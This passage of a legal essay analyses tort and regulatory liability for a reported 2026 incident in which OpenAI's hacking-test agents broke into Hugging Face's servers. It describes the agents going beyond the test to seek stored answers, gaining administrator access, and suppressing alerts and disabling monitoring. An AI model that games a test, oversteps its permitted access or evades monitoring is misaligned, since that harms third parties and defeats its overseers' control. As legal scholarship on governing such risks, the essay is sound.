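Weil replied a few months later that liability should be the main way of governing AI, partly because he doubts that officials can keep up with the leading developers. But a developer cannot pay more than it has, so liability gives it the weakest incentive to invent new safeguards against the largest catastrophes, unless punitive damages or insurance can overcome that limit.

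Chen and colleagues reach a conclusion between these positions in an economic model of AI-powered products. They find that making companies pay more than the harm from ordinary accidents can benefit society, which supports part of Weil's approach. But when companies can do research aimed at reducing extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best result, and regulating those risks can do better.

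Ramakrishnan has become more convinced that regulation is needed. In September 2024 he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed safety rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In his 2026 article he writes that these capabilities are now emerging, and that relying mainly on liability will become increasingly hard to defend.

Weil still sees a role for some regulation. He thinks developers may need security rules and government help to protect their models from foreign states. He also describes compulsory insurance as partly a form of advance regulation, because it could stop a developer from deploying a model. Compulsory insurance would give insurers much of the power that van der Merwe and colleagues would give to public officials, but many insurers are currently reluctant to cover AI at all.

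## The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion under each rule

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the servers of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had not released the models, and Hugging Face had nothing to do with the test. The case is a real version of the earlier escape example. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI announced the "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21 and attributed it to its own AI, so Hugging Face would not have to prove whose models they were.

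### What is known about the harm and the precautions

OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only within the test. OpenAI says the models reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the test's answers, KQED reports. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

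Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group. According to the lawsuit, the agents obtained confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems, and gained administrator-level access to several groups of its servers. No injuries or wrecked machines are known, and how much the intrusion cost Hugging Face is also unknown.

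OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. But it ran these tests without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. OpenAI later said that the safeguards in its products would have detected the event.

There were also other intrusions. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Some agents reached other organisations' employee records, including names, birth dates and addresses.

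### Whether OpenAI was careless

Hugging Face could base much of a negligence case on the timeline. LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. The agents attacked Hugging Face on July 10 and 11. If the allegation is right, OpenAI had a warning five days before the attack, and a jury would ask why it did not keep the tests paused until it understood the problem.

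Pausing a test usually costs little. Suppose a two-week pause would have cost OpenAI $2 million and removed a 5% chance of an intrusion that cost outsiders $100 million. The pause would have prevented $5 million of expected harm. Because that is more than the pause would have cost, OpenAI would have been negligent to continue under Judge Hand's formula.

Whether OpenAI should have used filters is harder to decide. It wanted to measure how well the models could hack, and a filter that blocked hacking would have spoiled the measurement. But a filter that only alerted staff would have left the test intact, and the main cost would have been paying people to respond to the alerts.

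They would have had to respond quickly. LASST, quoting OpenAI's technical report, alleges that the agents went from a first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access in under 13 hours. July 10 was a Friday, so an alert would have helped only if someone was on duty that night or over the weekend. OpenAI could also argue that monitoring might have failed, since it reported in October that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is a serious causation argument, but courts are often lenient on causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

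Hugging Face should have little trouble proving foreseeability. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges the company knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. OpenAI could reply that nothing like this had happened before, but Hugging Face needs to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

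The other incidents are weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several came to light only after July, including a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software. An attack that OpenAI had not noticed cannot prove that it knew of the danger on July 10, but it does suggest that nobody was watching carefully enough. Under negligence, a company is also responsible for dangers it should have known about.

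OpenAI's main public response to California is that the state has singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. In a negligence trial this would be an argument from industry custom, but under *The T.J. Hooper* a jury can find a whole industry careless. OpenAI would have a stronger argument if other developers had used better precautions and still lost control of their models.

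OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault. The agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials and a vulnerability that nobody had known about. A jury could reduce Hugging Face's award if the company had carelessly left the credentials exposed, but the jury could hardly blame it for failing to fix an unknown flaw.

### What Hugging Face could recover

Damages are the weakest part of the negligence claim. Hugging Face presumably had to spend money investigating the intrusion, replacing credentials and reassuring customers. Those losses are all financial, so the economic-loss rule would probably bar the claim.

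California's Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles had driven thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The court held that the gas company had no duty to protect the businesses from purely financial losses. Hugging Face has a somewhat better argument, because the agents entered its own systems, whereas the businesses were only near the leak. But it would still need to persuade a judge that this kind of intrusion damages property, or that the court should make an exception.

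Hugging Face might also have a claim under California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The Act lets the owner of a computer sue for compensation, including the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, which covers much of what Hugging Face probably spent. But it applies to people who access a computer "knowingly" and without permission, so proving that OpenAI was careless would not be enough. Hugging Face might therefore have strong evidence of fault but no easy way to recover damages.

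### Safety measures adopted after the intrusion

OpenAI has said that it has strengthened safeguards across its research systems since July (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Hugging Face could not ordinarily use this to prove that OpenAI was negligent, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and section 1151 of California's Evidence Code exclude later safety measures as evidence of negligence.

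The rule has two justifications. A company might hesitate to make a repair if a jury would treat it as an admission of fault. A repair also proves little about earlier conduct, because a careful company may learn of a danger only from the accident.

Despite the rule, Hugging Face could use the new monitoring to contradict an OpenAI witness who testified that closer monitoring of the tests was impossible. Hugging Face could also ask why the test went ahead without the filters that OpenAI already used in its products, because those filters were not a later measure. Many courts also distinguish a repair from an investigation of what went wrong, and might admit OpenAI's technical report even if they excluded the changes it led to.

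The rule excluding evidence of later safety measures can work differently under strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man hurt in a vehicle accident blamed an aluminium gearbox housing, which the manufacturer later replaced with an iron one. California's Supreme Court allowed the jury to hear about the change. It reasoned that the state's rule covers only proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", which a strict products liability claim does not require, and that a mass manufacturer has good reason to fix a dangerous product even if the fix can be used as evidence against it. The federal rule now also excludes later measures offered to prove a product defect.

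If Hugging Face claimed instead that the test was abnormally dangerous, the two sides might swap positions on this evidence. OpenAI would want to show that its new safeguards work, because a risk that reasonable care can remove does not justify strict liability. Hugging Face would want to show that agents escape despite them. OpenAI would have to be careful with this defence, because if it proved that ordinary safeguards prevent escapes, Hugging Face could ask why OpenAI had not used them in July.

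### Whether the test was abnormally dangerous

Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need a judge to classify a narrow activity, testing a model's ability to hack while some of its safeguards are off, as abnormally dangerous. It would not need to explain what OpenAI should have done between July 5 and July 10.

In the California case *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), a pest-control operator released poisonous gas in the basement of a commercial building. The gas spread into a pharmacy there and overcame an employee who came to work the next morning. The state's Supreme Court held the operator strictly liable, partly because the gas was so penetrating that even great care could not guarantee its containment, and partly because the public did not generally do such work. Hugging Face could cite this precedent and argue that a capable hacking model is just as hard to contain.

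But the July intrusion is poor evidence for that argument. California alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models "in a flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". If so, better care might well have prevented the attack, as it could have prevented the tank car leak in *Indiana Harbor*. A plaintiff may plead both negligence and strict liability, but strong proof of carelessness would show little about the risk that remains when developers are careful.

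The 80 other losses of control do not settle the matter either, because they could represent one test in ten or one in a million, and OpenAI may have been careless in many of them. A judge would need to know how many tests the company ran, what precautions it took in each, and how often agents reached outside systems.

OpenAI's response to California could help Hugging Face argue for strict liability. If losing control of agents is a challenge for every major lab, perhaps reasonable care cannot yet prevent it. A developer that answers a negligence claim by saying nobody knows how to solve the problem therefore gives the plaintiff evidence for strict liability.

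### Whether data theft is physical harm

Even if the test was abnormally dangerous, strict liability traditionally covers injury to people, land and physical belongings. The Third Restatement defines physical harm to property as the physical impairment of real property or "tangible personal property", so an agent that copies a file and leaves the original in place may not have caused physical harm.

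California's Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee sent thousands of unwanted emails to the company's staff, and Intel sued for interference with its computers. The court ruled against Intel by four votes to three because the messages had neither damaged the computers nor impaired their functioning, and it did not count annoyance or lost staff time as injury to the machines.

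*Hamidi* concerned a different tort, and its reasoning leaves Hugging Face an argument. LASST alleges that the agents introduced a "computer contaminant", a statutory term that includes malicious code. If Hugging Face had to take servers out of service to clean them, it could say that the intrusion impaired their functioning. A judge might still answer that the hardware was undamaged. A claim based only on stolen data and credentials would probably fail. Porcaro conceded this weakness when he used the incident to argue for treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous.

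The same conduct could have led the agents to break into a hospital and disable a patient's life support, in which case the requirement of physical harm would be no obstacle under either rule. Hugging Face's difficulty in recovering its losses is therefore a poor guide to how a court should treat the risk of the tests themselves.

### The lawsuits

Hugging Face has not been a party to either of the main lawsuits over the intrusion. LASST sued in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on November 16. Both named OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *WIRED* that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons".

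| | LASST | California |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of action | Unfair Competition Law, based on unfair practices and violations of the state's anti-hacking law | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance |
| Orders sought | Injunctions against unauthorised computer access and unfair practices | An injunction and an order to end the nuisance |
| Money sought | Lawyers' fees, but no damages | Surrender of profits, repayment of money others lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation |

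Neither suit pleads negligence or ultrahazardous activity as a cause of action. Other public plaintiffs have pleaded both rules, so the omission is a choice about these facts. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists common-law negligence and strict liability among the claims in Florida's June suit, which is about harm from a released product.

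The Unfair Competition Law is useful to LASST because it lets a plaintiff rely on a business's violation of some other law. LASST does not own the computers that the agents entered, so it could not easily sue for compensation under the anti-hacking law. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, it must still show that it lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had diverted staff time to oppose an insurer's policy. OpenAI can still dispute whether LASST's briefings were a loss caused by the intrusion or part of its normal work.

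LASST must also satisfy the "knowingly" requirement in the anti-hacking law. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI will presumably answer that nobody there knew about the attack until Hugging Face reported it. The July 5 warning helps LASST, but someone could know that a test system has a problem without knowing that agents will break into another company.

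California's nuisance claim is closer to tort law. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health or safety. Under the Second Restatement, someone who unintentionally causes a public nuisance is liable only if the conduct was negligent, reckless or abnormally dangerous, so either negligence or strict liability could enter the case indirectly. In some cases, California courts have also required that the defendant knew of the danger. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order against paint companies because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta accordingly alleges that OpenAI developed its models "knowingly" without adequate safeguards.

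OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". In reply to California, it says it takes misalignment seriously, has published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, and will keep working with the attorney general's office. Bonta disputes how cooperative OpenAI has been, alleging that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on the merits of either case.

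Other plaintiffs and officials want to restrict the activity itself. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a coalition of states demanded in August that OpenAI stop the testing that led to the hack. On November 12, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, citing the July intrusion (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to prohibit these companies from developing systems more capable than their best ones on November 12. Such an order would require a judge to decide on activity levels, which Shavell thinks courts usually lack the information to do.

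### California's bar on blaming the AI

LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026. The section bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore could not escape liability to Hugging Face merely by saying that the agents chose their target on their own.

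The section removes one defence but does not impose strict liability, because the plaintiff's burden of proof stays the same. In a negligence suit, Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a loss the law recognises. The section also preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

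Under section 1714.46, the careful developer in the escape example could not tell the jury that the model alone was to blame. It could still defeat a negligence claim, though not a strict liability claim, by showing that it had taken every reasonable precaution.

The section is harder to apply to LASST's claim. When OpenAI says that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing, LASST can argue that this is the forbidden defence in other words. OpenAI can reply that it is denying something the plaintiff must prove under the anti-hacking law. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, because a rule against blaming the AI does not establish what anyone at the company knew.
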